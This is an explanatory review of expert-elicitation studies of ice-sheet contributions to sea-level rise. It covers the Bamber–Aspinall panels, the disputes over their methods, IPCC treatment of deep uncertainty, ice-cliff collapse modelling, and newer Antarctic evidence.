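For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 leading ice-sheet experts in 2010. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same eleven main questions again in 2012. Each expert gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100.

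The weights came from only four seed questions, which Bamber and Aspinall concede is fewer than they wanted. It is hard to distinguish a good expert from a bad one with four seeds. If one true value falls in each of an expert's four bands, two of the four lie outside her 90% ranges, yet she still scores 0.25 for statistical accuracy. With the same proportion of values in each band on sixteen seeds, she would score 0.001.

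To combine these answers into a total, the two researchers fitted a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve, to the pooled percentiles for each ice sheet. They drew 10,000 random values from each curve and added them across the ice sheets. They assumed a correlation of 0.7 between Greenland and West Antarctica, and of −0.2 between East Antarctica and each of the other two. The total rate in 2100 had a median of 5.4 millimetres a year and a 95th percentile of 17.6.

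Finally, they assumed the rate would rise linearly from 0.9 millimetres a year in 2010. The average rate over the 90 years is then halfway between the first and the last. A final rate of 5.4 millimetres a year gives 90 × 3.15 millimetres, or about 28 centimetres, and a final rate of 17.6 gives about 83 centimetres. Bamber and Aspinall report 29 centimetres for the median and 84 for the 95th percentile. About two thirds of the median came from Greenland, while West Antarctica had the longest upper tail.

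Running the elicitation in both 2010 and 2012 showed which views were stable. The pooled distributions were very similar, except that the 95th percentile for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year while its median hardly changed. The experts also judged whether the recent ice loss was a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation, which matters a great deal for any projection. The performance-weighted average probability of a long-term trend rose from 34% to 50%, so in 2012 the panel as a whole favoured neither explanation.

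### The dispute over the 84 centimetres

In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal (2015) reworked the data and objected to the headline figure of 84 centimetres. The experts had given rates for single ice sheets in a single year, and the analysts had supplied the steps from those rates to a total for all three ice sheets over most of a century.

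The choice of curve mattered most. A lognormal curve has a lowest possible value, and no expert had been able to give one. Moving this limit has little effect on the middle of the curve but stretches or shrinks the upper tail. When de Vries and van de Wal fitted curves that passed exactly through all three pooled percentiles, the median total stayed at 29 centimetres but the 95th percentile rose to 117. When they set the lower limit at −3 millimetres a year for every ice sheet, the 95th percentile fell to 70. They concluded that a 95th percentile anywhere from 70 to 120 centimetres was consistent with what the experts had said.

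They also thought the pooled figures hid how much the experts disagreed. The pooled 95th percentile for West Antarctica was near the top of the individual answers because a few experts with very high estimates also had high weights. They instead weighted all 13 experts equally. They drew a low, a middle and a high value at random from the spread of answers for each ice sheet, calculated the total, and repeated this 10,000 times. The 95th percentile had a typical value of 53 centimetres, and half of the results were between 38 and 77 centimetres.

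Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that the alternative amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, a method that had scored badly for accuracy on real panels. They also corrected de Vries and van de Wal's claim that the weights drew on the experts' self-ratings, since the weights used only the seed questions. On the lognormal curves, they said their software accepted negative values without anyone having to choose a lower limit, and they agreed that other curves were possible.

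In *Response to commentary*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) questioned why nobody had asked the experts to estimate the total directly, which would have tested all the intermediate steps at once. They pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had any appreciable weight. They also could not reproduce the pooled figures from the published tables, even the equally weighted ones, which they expected to be simple averages. The mismatch may arise because the classical model averages densities, not percentiles.

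The reply gives good reason to reject the 53 centimetres but much less support for the 84. If a technical choice that no expert made can move the 95th percentile from 70 to 117 centimetres, the figure partly reflects the analysts' judgement.

### The 2018 workshops

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, avoided several of these problems in the second exercise. They asked for the total contribution up to a given year instead of the rate in that year. They used 16 seed questions and asked experts how the processes depended on each other. They also dropped the lognormal curve and spread the probability evenly between each expert's percentiles, as is normal in the classical model.

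The organisers looked for experts who had published on ice sheets in the previous five years or so and had taken part in the field's large joint projects. They also wanted a balance of age, gender and speciality, and avoided inviting several people from one research group. In their experience, a panel needs at least six experts, and having more than 20 improves the combined judgement little. Of the 31 people they invited, four could not come, five did not wish to, and 22 took part. Thirteen met in Washington, DC, in January 2018 and nine met near London in February. Each group met for two days and answered the same questions.

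Months beforehand, the organisers sent everyone a note that explained the scoring and gave a sample seed question from the earlier study: what was the average amount of ice that Iceland's nine main ice caps gained or lost through snowfall and melting in 2009–2010? A glaciologist would know roughly what to expect but probably wouldn't remember the figure.

The target questions covered accumulation, runoff and discharge for each of the three ice sheets. The experts considered the years 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 under two temperature paths, one levelling off in 2100 at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and the other at 5 °C. They therefore gave three percentiles for each of up to 72 quantities.

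Bamber and colleagues specified temperatures rather than emissions because they wanted a judgement about ice alone. If they had specified emissions, each glaciologist would first have had to guess the resulting warming, which is a question for other specialists. Two experts with identical views about ice could then have given very different answers. The 2012 panel's main estimate had this weakness because it relied on the experts' own expectations of warming, which came to about 3.5 °C by 2100.

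Each workshop began with a group discussion of the target questions, to clear up misunderstandings. The experts then answered everything privately, which took six to eight hours. That evening the organisers calculated preliminary pooled distributions, which they presented the next day, inviting revisions. According to Bamber and colleagues, the discussion brought out the reasons behind many answers, but few people changed their numbers. In a questionnaire about their reasoning, 18 of the 22 experts attributed Greenland's faster ice loss largely or entirely to outside causes such as warming, a clear change since 2012. On West Antarctica they were still split, with seven on each side and eight in the middle.

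### Misread definitions

Some experts misunderstood the questions despite the discussions. In the study's supplement, Bamber and colleagues report that one European expert had understood accumulation, runoff and discharge differently from how the questionnaire used them, and that they confirmed this by asking the expert. An American expert had misread the baseline, the 2000–2010 rate of ice loss from which everyone was supposed to measure changes. The organisers could not review the answers with this expert in time. They excluded both experts, leaving 20.

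A third misunderstanding emerged only at the second workshop. The questionnaire defined discharge as all the ice that crosses the grounding line. Where ice rests on ground below sea level, part of it already occupies space that seawater will fill when the ice goes, so only the ice above the level at which it would float raises the sea. Eighteen of the 22 experts had given the amount that raises sea level, and four had given total discharge. One of the four had a high score and a large weight, so the organisers converted that expert's Antarctic answers using ratios from a computer model of a shrinking ice sheet. The correction was sensible, but it means that an important part of what looks like pure expert judgement depends partly on a model.

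All three problems arose even though the participants were specialists in the subject and had received a written briefing and taken part in a group discussion. Emailing the questionnaire without these steps would probably have led to more such problems and made them harder to notice.

### How the experts scored

Accuracy scores ranged from about 0.00000001 to 0.52. Eight of the 20 experts scored above 0.01, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. That share is typical, since Resources reports about 40% in comparable studies. Only six experts scored above 0.05.

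A cutoff of 0.399 maximised the pooled expert's combined score, but only two people cleared it. Bamber and colleagues used 0.01 instead to keep experts from both workshops. Judging by the pooled distributions' scores on the seed questions, the lower cutoff seems to have reduced performance very little.

| Pooled distribution | Experts with weight | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
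| Equal weights | 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Performance weights, cutoff 0.01 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Performance weights, cutoff 0.399 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Performance weighting has a built-in advantage here because the same 16 seed questions were used to set the weights. Even with the lower cutoff, the two highest-scoring experts (numbers 3 and 14) together held 58% of the weight, and no one else had more than 11%.

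### What the 2018 panel expected

The following figures from Bamber and colleagues give the combined contribution of the three ice sheets since 2000, in centimetres. The experts estimated changes from the 2000–2010 rate, so the figures also include the 0.76 millimetres a year that the ice sheets would add if that rate continued.

| Year | Median at +2 °C | 5th–95th percentile at +2 °C | Median at +5 °C | 5th–95th percentile at +5 °C |
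|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 1–27 | 12 | 1–38 |
| 2100 | 26 | 3–81 | 51 | 7–178 |
| 2200 | 72 | 5–231 | 130 | 5–750 |
| 2300 | 120 | 0–426 | 225 | 14–988 |

The temperature path makes little difference to the median in 2050. By 2100, the median at +5 °C is double that of the cooler path, and the 95th percentile at +5 °C is three and a half times the median. At the 2000–2010 rate, the ice sheets would add 7.6 centimetres by 2100, so a 5th percentile of 3 or 7 centimetres means the experts saw a small chance that ice loss would slow. Heavier snowfall over Antarctica could cause this.

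The ice sheets' shares also change as the total grows. At +5 °C in 2100, Greenland supplies about half of the average contribution of 67 centimetres. In the worst tenth of cases, where the total exceeds 141 centimetres, the average is 194 centimetres, with 60 from Greenland, 95 from West Antarctica and 39 from East Antarctica. Melting in Greenland increases fairly steadily with temperature, but very high totals require the self-sustaining retreat that glaciologists fear in Antarctica.

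The usual "likely" range stops at the 83rd percentile, which for 2200 at +5 °C is 251 centimetres. A planner who sees only that range would not know that the experts gave a one-in-twenty chance to a contribution above 750 centimetres, about three times as large.

Bamber and colleagues added standard projections for the other causes of sea-level rise, mainly the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers. At +5 °C, the total rise by 2100 has a median of 111 centimetres and a 90% range of 62 to 238. At +2 °C, the median is 69 and the range is 36 to 126.

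The 2012 panel had about 3.5 °C of warming in mind, so its estimates are best compared with the midpoint between the two warming scenarios used in 2018. At that midpoint, the median is roughly 38 centimetres and the 95th percentile roughly 130, compared with 29 and 84 in the earlier study. The questions differed too much for an exact comparison, but the experts had clearly become more uncertain after six years of research. Bamber and colleagues think this is because glaciologists had discovered new ways for ice sheets to lose ice, including the collapse of tall cliffs, before they could work out how much each one matters.

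The two workshops also give a rough test of whether another panel would have produced the same answer. With the best weights for each group, and without the baseline rate, the median for 2100 at +5 °C was 48 centimetres for the Americans and 42 for the Europeans, and the 95th percentiles were 157 and 198. Bamber and colleagues see good general agreement here, which is fair for the totals. But the groups differed on the individual ice sheets. The American 95th percentiles were 100 centimetres for Greenland and 68 for West Antarctica, while the European ones were 53 and 106, so the similar totals are weaker evidence of a shared understanding than they first appear.

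### How the experts judged tail dependence

The 95th percentile of a total equals the sum of its parts' 95th percentiles only if the parts always reach their extremes together. For 2300 at +5 °C, before adding the baseline rate, the three ice sheets have 95th percentiles of 498, 332 and 378 centimetres, which add up to 1,208. If the ice sheets were independent, the chance of all three exceeding their 95th percentiles would be 0.05 cubed, or about one in 8,000, and the 95th percentile of the total would be much lower than 1,208. The correct figure therefore depends on how likely the ice sheets are to make large contributions to sea level together.

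An ordinary correlation may not capture tail dependence, the tendency of two quantities to take extreme values together. The briefing note gives the example of Jakobshavn and Petermann, two Greenland glaciers more than 1,200 kilometres apart. In normal conditions, local weather drives the losses at each glacier, so the losses are largely unrelated. But a huge loss at Jakobshavn would suggest warming over a wide area, which would probably affect Petermann too.

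The organisers asked experts for pairs of conditional probabilities to measure how the quantities were related. If Greenland's discharge is above your median, what is the chance that its runoff is also above your median? If its discharge is above your 95th percentile, what is the chance that its runoff is too? For unrelated quantities, the answers are 50% and 5%. Experts could give a number or choose a phrase such as "weak positive", which the organisers translated into probabilities.

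The second question is necessary because two relationships can look the same in the middle and very different at the extremes. Analysts often assume that quantities are linked in the way normally distributed ones are. With a correlation of 0.8, this assumption gives 79% for the first question and 50% for the second. Figures in Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, show that another standard form of dependence gives 78% and 76%. Asking only about medians would not distinguish the two forms, although an extreme outcome in both quantities is about 1.5 times as likely under the second.

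Nine quantities form 36 pairs, too many to ask about, so the organisers chose ten pairs and added the three links between the ice sheets' discharges. They asked only about 2100 at +5 °C and applied the answers to every other date and to the cooler path. For each of the eight weighted experts, they built a joint distribution that matched the expert's percentiles and came as close as possible to the stated dependences. They drew random values from it, added runoff and discharge, subtracted accumulation, and summed over the ice sheets. Finally, they averaged the eight experts' distributions for the total.

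For 2300 at +5 °C, this gave a 95th percentile of 966 centimetres, 17% higher than the 823 centimetres found if the ice sheets were independent. In their reanalysis for 2100, Kurowicka and colleagues found that dependence raised the 95th percentile from 148 to 165 centimetres but lowered the median from 48 to 44. The 99th percentile rose from about 2 metres to about 2.6. They also give a 4.8% chance of more than 2 metres, which is hard to reconcile with a 95th percentile of 165 centimetres. The original study's summary that dependence raises estimates "by roughly 15%" is therefore fair only for the upper tail.

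These adjustments rest on weaker evidence than the percentiles do, because the seed questions did not test judgements of dependence. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. Expert 27 thought that runoff and accumulation in Greenland were unrelated in general but strongly linked at the extremes, and that each was closely tied to discharge. Kurowicka and colleagues could not find a joint distribution, among the types they used, that fit all of these judgements. Still, assuming independence is also a judgement, and a less plausible one, because the same warming acts on all three ice sheets.

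### Surveys of many experts without scoring

Benjamin Horton and colleagues ran much simpler surveys in 2014 and 2020. For the second, *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (Horton, Khan and colleagues, 2020), they identified 878 people who had published at least six papers on sea level in five years, and received usable answers from 106. They asked for the total sea-level rise by 2100 and 2300 under a low and a high emissions scenario, used no seed questions, and treated all the answers equally.

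Because the experts estimated the total directly, the analysts needed none of the intermediate steps that de Vries and van de Wal had criticised. The panel was also far larger and more varied. But seven in eight eligible experts did not take part, and nobody knows whether the 106 who did were good at judging uncertainty.

For 2100 under high emissions, the 2020 survey gave a median of 93 centimetres and a 90% range of 45 to 165. The 2014 figures were almost the same, at 92 and 46 to 157. Between the two surveys, the median for 2300 rose from 2.3 to 3.3 metres and the 95th percentile from 4.9 to 7.8, and respondents' comments suggest that new studies of ice-cliff collapse caused the rise. The 2018 panel's total for 2100, under roughly comparable warming, had a median of 111 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 238. Its median was 19% higher than the 2020 survey's, but the 95th percentile,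 in the upper tail that matters for flood defences, was 44% higher.

Horton and colleagues suggest that ice-sheet specialists may see more danger than the wider field does, since only 13% of their respondents named ice sheets as their speciality. They found no relationship between respondents' disciplines and their projections, but with so few ice specialists they could easily have missed one. The pooling method may explain part of the gap. Horton and colleagues assumed that everyone's percentiles were imperfect readings of one underlying distribution, which treats disagreement largely as noise, whereas averaging densities turns it into a wider range.

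### The choices that moved the answer most

The choice of whose answers to count had the largest effect. The clearest case is a pilot study in which the organisers first tested their questions on tail dependence with nine experts from the 2012 panel. The experts estimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 at +3 °C, and Bamber and colleagues report the results in millimetres.

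| Method in the +3 °C pilot | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, independence | 238 | 581 | 1,120 |
| Performance weights, independence | 71 | 307 | 719 |
| Performance weights, dependence without tail dependence | 64 | 305 | 749 |
| Performance weights, with tail dependence | 71 | 292 | 785 |

Performance weighting gave weight to only two of the nine experts and nearly halved the median. It lowered the 95th percentile by 401 millimetres, while tail dependence and ordinary dependence together raised it by 66. The equally weighted median at +3 °C is higher than the 2018 panel's median at +5 °C, which was 430 millimetres excluding the baseline rate. The equally weighted results therefore suggest that glaciologists became less worried between the two exercises, while the performance-weighted results suggest the opposite. Colson and Cooke's cross-validation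 slightly favoured equal weights for the 2012 ice-sheet panel, so it is not obvious that the conclusion from equal weights is wrong.

In 2018, excluding the poor scorers changed the result much more than weighting the rest by performance. The mean shows this best because dependence does not change it. For 2100 at +5 °C, before adding the baseline rate, the mean contribution was 86 centimetres with all 20 experts weighted equally and 63 with equal weights for only the eight who passed the test. Weighting those eight by performance lowered it to 59.

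The height of the cutoff matters more for distant dates. For 2300 at +5 °C, the 95th percentile is 966 centimetres for the eight experts and 750 centimetres for the American panel weighted with its own optimal cutoff. This difference is larger than the effect of dependence, and the theory leaves the organisers free to choose the cutoff that produces it.

Even with a careful procedure, the result can depend heavily on one or two experts. In the reanalysis by Kurowicka and colleagues, expert 3 expected an average contribution of 79 centimetres by 2100 at +5 °C and expert 14 expected 43, although both had passed the same test with the highest scores on the panel. Leaving out expert 3 would have lowered the pooled mean from 59 centimetres to about 51, while leaving out expert 14 instead would have raised it to about 65.

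## How elicited sea-level ranges were used and later tested

Coastal planners rarely read elicitation studies. Most get their numbers from the IPCC, or from national and regional panels that adapt the IPCC's projections to their own coasts. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how elicited figures reach planners through these assessments. Kopp and Oppenheimer also worked on the study of the 2018 panel, and Kopp was a lead author of the IPCC's 2021 chapter on sea level.

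### How the IPCC treated ice it could not model

The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctica could disintegrate, and added that nobody could tell whether the models of the day were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The first three IPCC reports left rapid ice loss out of their projection tables. They described a large contribution from Antarctica within a century as unlikely in 1990, of low likelihood in 1995 and very unlikely in 2001. The 1995 report made this judgment right after conceding that too little was known to quantify the risk. Kopp and colleagues think the early reports treated a poorly understood event as an improbable one.

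By the 2007 report, satellites had shown changes that the models could not explain. The authors chose not to give a best estimate or a likely range. They published the spread of model results and listed separately up to 17 centimetres that faster ice discharge might add by the end of the century. They left this amount out of the totals because they could not assess its likelihood. Some observers called this courageous, while others expected confusion because the totals included some ice processes and not others. Britain's 2009 assessment handled this well and built its own high-end scenario for contingency planning. But Kopp and colleagues suspect that other users planned from the incomplete totals alone.

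The IPCC's 2013 report went back to giving likely ranges. As with temperature, it gave the range holding 90% of model results only about a 66% chance of containing the true value. This was also expert judgement, but it was informal, without seed questions or scores. The report added that a collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could contribute several tenths of a metre more.

Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the IPCC's 2013 sea-level ranges without help from an IPCC author. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value, which undid the IPCC's correction, and none interpreted the range as the IPCC intended. Four of the five tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason. Warnings in footnotes or text seem to get lost when people copy the table.

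Elicited numbers first appeared in an IPCC projection figure in a 2019 special report, which showed the 2018 panel's results as separate bars. Its authors advised planners with little tolerance for risk to look above the likely range and to consider expert elicitation. That year, New Jersey's science panel went further and combined model projections with the 2018 panel's estimates, so that the models set the lower end of each range and the experts set the upper end. State guidance then told planners to choose among three values according to how much risk they could accept: a central value, one with less than a 17% chance of being exceeded, and one with less than a 5% chance. Builders in New Jersey who choose the more cautious values are therefore relying on the upper tail of the elicitation.

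### The 2021 report and the probability box

In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected sea level using four estimates of ice loss. Two came from large sets of ice-sheet models, the third from the only Antarctic model that included ice-cliff collapse (MICI), and the fourth from the 2018 panel's answers. The IPCC had medium confidence in the first two and low confidence in the others. In IPCC reports, confidence describes the amount of evidence and how far experts agree about it, not the probability of an outcome. Kopp and colleagues attribute the low rating to limited evidence and low agreement on MICI, and potentially on other processes that the panel had in mind.

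The main projections use only the medium-confidence methods. Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Ocean Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, give a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres above the 1995–2014 average by 2100 under very high emissions. They state that this range excludes ice processes subject to deep uncertainty, which could together add more than a metre.

The authors used a probability box, or p-box, to show all four methods together. For each percentile, they recorded the lowest and highest values that any method gave. Suppose one method has 17th and 83rd percentiles of 60 and 90 centimetres, and another has 70 and 160. The box runs from 60 to 160 centimetres. Each method puts 66% of its probability between its own two percentiles, which both lie inside the box, so under every method the true value has at least a 66% chance of falling inside it. The box is wider when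 the methods disagree more.

Under very high emissions, the box for all four methods runs from about 60 to 160 centimetres in 2100, and its highest 95th percentile is 230 centimetres. In the report's summary for policymakers, the 160-centimetre value is the end of a dashed curve labelled a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline. The label is easy to misread because the IPCC's definition of "low likelihood" also covers outcomes whose probability is not well known. The IPCC did not assign the curve a probability.

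A p-box shows disagreement but does not resolve it. In *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise*, Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024) calculated that the chance of a rise above one metre by 2100 under very high emissions ranges from 2% to 51%, depending on the method. A planner comparing the cost of a sea wall with the expected damage needs a narrower range.

The box also covers only two emissions scenarios, one low and one very high, because the research behind the low-confidence methods covered no others. The 2018 panel, for example, considered only two temperature paths. Current policies put emissions between the two scenarios, and Kopp and colleagues call this gap a notable limitation. The methods' ranges for 2300 also do not overlap under very high emissions. The model with ice-cliff collapse gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, and the other methods together give 1.7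 to 6.3 metres.

### Fusing four projections into one

Grandey and colleagues proposed a way to turn the box into a single distribution. They assumed that the medium-confidence models are reliable for the middle of the distribution but understate the extremes, and that the low-confidence methods contain useful information about the extremes.

Let *M*(*p*) be the average of the two medium-confidence methods at percentile *p*, with *p* written as a fraction. Let *B*(*p*) be the outer edge of the box, which is the highest of the four values above the median and the lowest of the four below it. The fused value is

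*F*(*p*) = *w*(*p*) × *M*(*p*) + [1 − *w*(*p*)] × *B*(*p*)

The weight *w* on the medium-confidence average is 1 between the 17th and 83rd percentiles and falls linearly to 0 at the 0th and 100th. At the 95th percentile, *w* is 0.05/0.17, or 0.29. Under very high emissions, the outer edge at that percentile is 2.3 metres, so it contributes 0.71 × 2.3, or about 1.6 metres. The medium-confidence average contributes another 0.3 metres, for a total of 1.9 metres. The 90% range is 0.5 to 1.9 metres under very high emissions and 0.3 to 1.0 metres under low emissions.

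The fused chance of exceeding one metre under very high emissions is 16%, a figure largely determined by the weighting rule. Up to the 83rd percentile, the fusion follows the medium-confidence models, whose projections are still below one metre at that point. The chance of exceeding one metre therefore cannot be higher than 17%, however high the probability from the experts or the ice-cliff model. The four methods' probabilities range from 2% to 51%, so a plain average of them would lie between 14% and 39%.

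The shape of the weighting also affects the tail. Grandey and colleagues considered a triangular weight, which equals 1 only at the median, but chose the flat-topped version to stay consistent with the IPCC's likely range. With the triangular weight, *w* at the 95th percentile would be 0.1, and the high-end figure would be about 2.2 metres instead of 1.9.

Grandey and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting is an additional layer of expert judgement. They suggest that a body such as the IPCC could supply it, and recommend publishing the p-box or the separate projections alongside the fusion. Their assumptions are reasonable, but nobody has tested them the way panels are tested with seed questions. The fusion also averages percentiles, a method that often scored poorly when Colson and Cooke applied it to experts. That result doesn't carry over directly, because the fusion is designed to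 keep the wide tails.

### Fitting a model to what experts said

Another option is to use the experts' answers to adjust a model. Experts can often say how much ice they expect Antarctica to lose by 2100, but few have any intuition about the value of an abstract model parameter. Probabilistic inversion works backwards from estimates like these to the parameter values. Risk analysts made the method prominent around 2000 in work on nuclear hazards.

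The simplest version reweights a set of model runs. Suppose an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 1, 8 and 40 centimetres, and an analyst runs a model 1,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. The analyst counts the results in each of the four bands set by those percentiles, then gives the runs in each band equal weights that add up to the expert's probability for that band.

| Result of the run | Number of runs | Expert's probability | Weight of each run |
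|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 cm | 200 | 5% | 0.025% |
| 1–8 cm | 500 | 45% | 0.09% |
| 8–40 cm | 250 | 45% | 0.18% |
| Above 40 cm | 50 | 5% | 0.1% |

The weighted runs now reproduce the expert's answer, and their parameters form a distribution consistent with it. The analyst can use this distribution to run the model for dates or temperatures the elicitation didn't cover.

Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017), in *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses*, applied a more elaborate form of the method to a simple Antarctic model with 15 uncertain parameters. Two of them control rapid collapse, which begins when the temperature passes a threshold and then continues at a fixed rate. Their expert input was a range of 13 to 62 centimetres by 2100, from a 2008 study of how fast glaciers can move. That study gave no probability distribution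 for the range, so they tried three distributions of different shapes.

| Information used | Antarctic contribution by 2100, 5th–95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Observations and geological evidence only | 3–75 cm |
| The same plus the expert range, flat shape | 15–58 cm |
| The same plus the expert range, bell shape | 15–55 cm |
| The same plus the expert range, skewed shape | 18–49 cm |

The flat version of the expert range also narrowed the threshold's 90% range, from 1.5–7.0 °C of global warming to 1.8–5.6 °C. The rate of collapse stayed poorly known because an estimate for 2100 alone can't separate an early, slow collapse from a later, faster one. An extra 40 centimetres by 2100 could come from a collapse that starts in 2060 at 10 millimetres a year or from one that starts in 2080 at 20 millimetres a year.

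The narrower projections for 2100 mostly reflect the expert range the analysts put in, since adding observations to that range barely changed the result. The observations alone allowed up to 75 centimetres, and the upper end fell because the 2008 study had set its limit at 62. If that limit was too low, the inversion has built the error into the model's parameters, where it is harder to see. Fuller and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the method and suggest that others apply it to several experts' answers.

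### How far the 2018 panel relied on one model

When the 2018 panel met, experts who wanted to account for ice-cliff collapse had only one model to consult. Its 2016 version projected that Antarctica would raise sea level by up to a metre by 2100, and by more than 15 metres by 2300, under high emissions. Its developers lowered these figures to about 0.35 metres and 9 metres in 2021, three years after the panel met.

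In the model, an ice cliff begins to fail when it stands more than 80 metres above the water, and above 100 metres it retreats at a maximum of 10 metres a day. The developers based this rule on a few observations of two glaciers, Jakobshavn in Greenland and Crane on the Antarctic Peninsula.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the panel's upper tail comes from this model, because the experts estimated each ice sheet's total discharge without dividing it by mechanism. Bamber and colleagues thought that the discovery of processes such as cliff collapse had made the panel less certain than its predecessor, so the model probably influenced some of the high answers. The developers have since revised the model, but an analyst can't subtract its effect from those answers and would have to ask the experts again.

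This also matters for the IPCC's p-box, which shows the ice-cliff model and the panel as two separate methods. Both indicate that sea level could rise much further than other models suggest, but if the panel relied partly on the ice-cliff model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

### Testing ice cliffs with three models

The most direct test so far is *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, by Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024). They replaced the old cliff rule with one from detailed simulations of how ice bends and breaks. Under the new rule, cliffs up to 135 metres above the water are stable. Cliffs just above that height retreat slowly, at around a metre a day, but the rate rises steeply with height and has no maximum, so a very tall cliff could retreat faster than under the old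 rule. The team put the rule into three ice-sheet models with different grids and numerical methods, and concentrated on Thwaites Glacier.

The first experiment started from the glacier's state in 2015, with all the floating ice removed at once, and ran the models for 100 years. The ice front stayed close to where it began. The grounding line sits on a shallow ridge, so only a few places had cliffs taller than 135 metres, and even there the ice broke off at no more than 6 or 7 metres a day.

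In these simulations, the glacier's flow also counteracted runaway retreat. An ice front moves inland only if ice breaks off faster than the glacier replaces it. Without the shelf to hold it back, the ice sped up by as much as 3 kilometres a year. As it stretched, the ice near the front thinned by 100 to 150 metres a year, which lowered the cliff. The ice behind the front had therefore thinned before the front reached it, whereas the original hypothesis was that retreat would expose ever thicker ice.

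The second experiment was meant to produce taller cliffs. Morlighem and colleagues forced the grounding line back by a kilometre a year for 50 years, into a basin more than 1,000 metres deep, and then removed the floating ice again. Large parts of the front now stood above 135 metres. In all three models, the front retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped. In further runs, the retreat became unstoppable only when ice broke off 25 times as fast.

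Many of the modelling choices made collapse more likely. Real ice shelves take time to break up, which gives the glacier time to thin, and loose icebergs in front of a cliff can help support it. The models left out both effects and used the fastest breaking rates in the source study.

However, all three models used the same cliff rule. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on how a model calculates ice flow, but it provides little evidence about whether the rule is right. The researchers who developed the rule called it conservative, meaning real cliffs may fail at lower heights and retreat faster, and three of them also co-wrote the 2024 study. The models left out ordinary iceberg calving, held the climate constant, and ran for only 20 years in the second experiment. The study also provides no evidence against the older idea of marine ice sheet instability, which doesn't require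 tall cliffs.

The experiments make a rapid cliff collapse at Thwaites this century much less likely than the 2016 model suggested. They don't rule it out, because the safety margin of 25 depends on a rule that nobody has been able to check against a collapsing Antarctic cliff.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2016 model also drew support from the last warm period between ice ages, around 125,000 years ago. Many researchers thought the sea had stood 6 to 9 metres higher then than it does today, which seemed to require a large loss of Antarctic ice. The model could produce such a loss, but only with the Ronne–Filchner and Ross ice shelves gone.

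Wolff, Mulvaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial*, tested this with an ice core from Skytrain Ice Rise, at the inland edge of the Ronne shelf. The open sea is now 680 kilometres away. If the shelf had disappeared, the open sea would have been much closer and the ice would contain far more sea salt. Ice from 126,000 to 120,000 years ago contains no more salt than recent ice, and the early part of it contains less. Oxygen isotopes in the core suggest that West Antarctica lost some of its ice, but not nearly all.

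The core is missing the warmest years, before about 126,000 years ago, but Wolff and colleagues argue that the shelf is unlikely to have vanished and regrown while the climate was still warm. Recent estimates of sea level at that time are also lower, at 1.2 to 5.3 metres above today's in one study and 0.4 to 2.7 metres in another. These findings affect other models besides the ice-cliff model. Fuller and colleagues, for instance, had calibrated theirs to an Antarctic contribution of 3.6 to 7.4 metres in that period, a range they took from the 2016 ice-cliff study.

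Other recent work suggests faster ice loss for reasons unrelated to cliffs. Seawater can push kilometres beneath the ice past the grounding line, which most models treat as a sharp boundary. According to *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model*, a model could reproduce nearly three decades of observed retreat only when it included a melting zone 2 to 5 kilometres wide. With that zone, the model projects that Thwaites alone would add up to 3 centimetres to sea level by 2100 without further warming, about double earlier projections.

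Water under the ice has a similar effect on longer timescales. *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise* compares several ways of modelling this water in the region that feeds Pine Island and Thwaites glaciers. One produced nearly ten times as much ice flow into the sea by 2300 as the others. The start of rapid retreat also varied, from about 2095 to 2215.

Observations of Pine Island Glacier are also worrying. *Near-total loss of buttressing stresses observed on Pine Island Ice Shelf* reports that the shelf has almost stopped holding back the glacier, and that it sped up by nearly 900 metres a year between 2017 and 2022. The grounding line is now close to a position that earlier modelling identified as a tipping point. How quickly the glacier will lose ice remains deeply uncertain.

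Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, simulated how much ice would eventually remain at each level of warming. In their simulations, warming of 1 to 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures commits about 40% of West Antarctica's vulnerable ice to melting, which would raise sea level by about 2.1 metres. The world has already warmed by about 1.3 °C. But the loss could take centuries or longer, so these results are compatible with a small or a large contribution to sea-level rise by 2100.

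The newer evidence weakens one reason for the 2018 panel's high upper tail and strengthens others. An expert who gave a high 95th percentile because of cliff collapse may have been wrong about the mechanism but still given a sensible number. The ice-cliff model now looks less convincing, but that alone is not a good reason to lower the panel's estimates.

### Negative learning

Research has often widened the range of sea-level projections, though people usually expect research to narrow a range. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* describes how assessments have diverged in recent decades because modelling and understanding improved, an effect known as negative learning.

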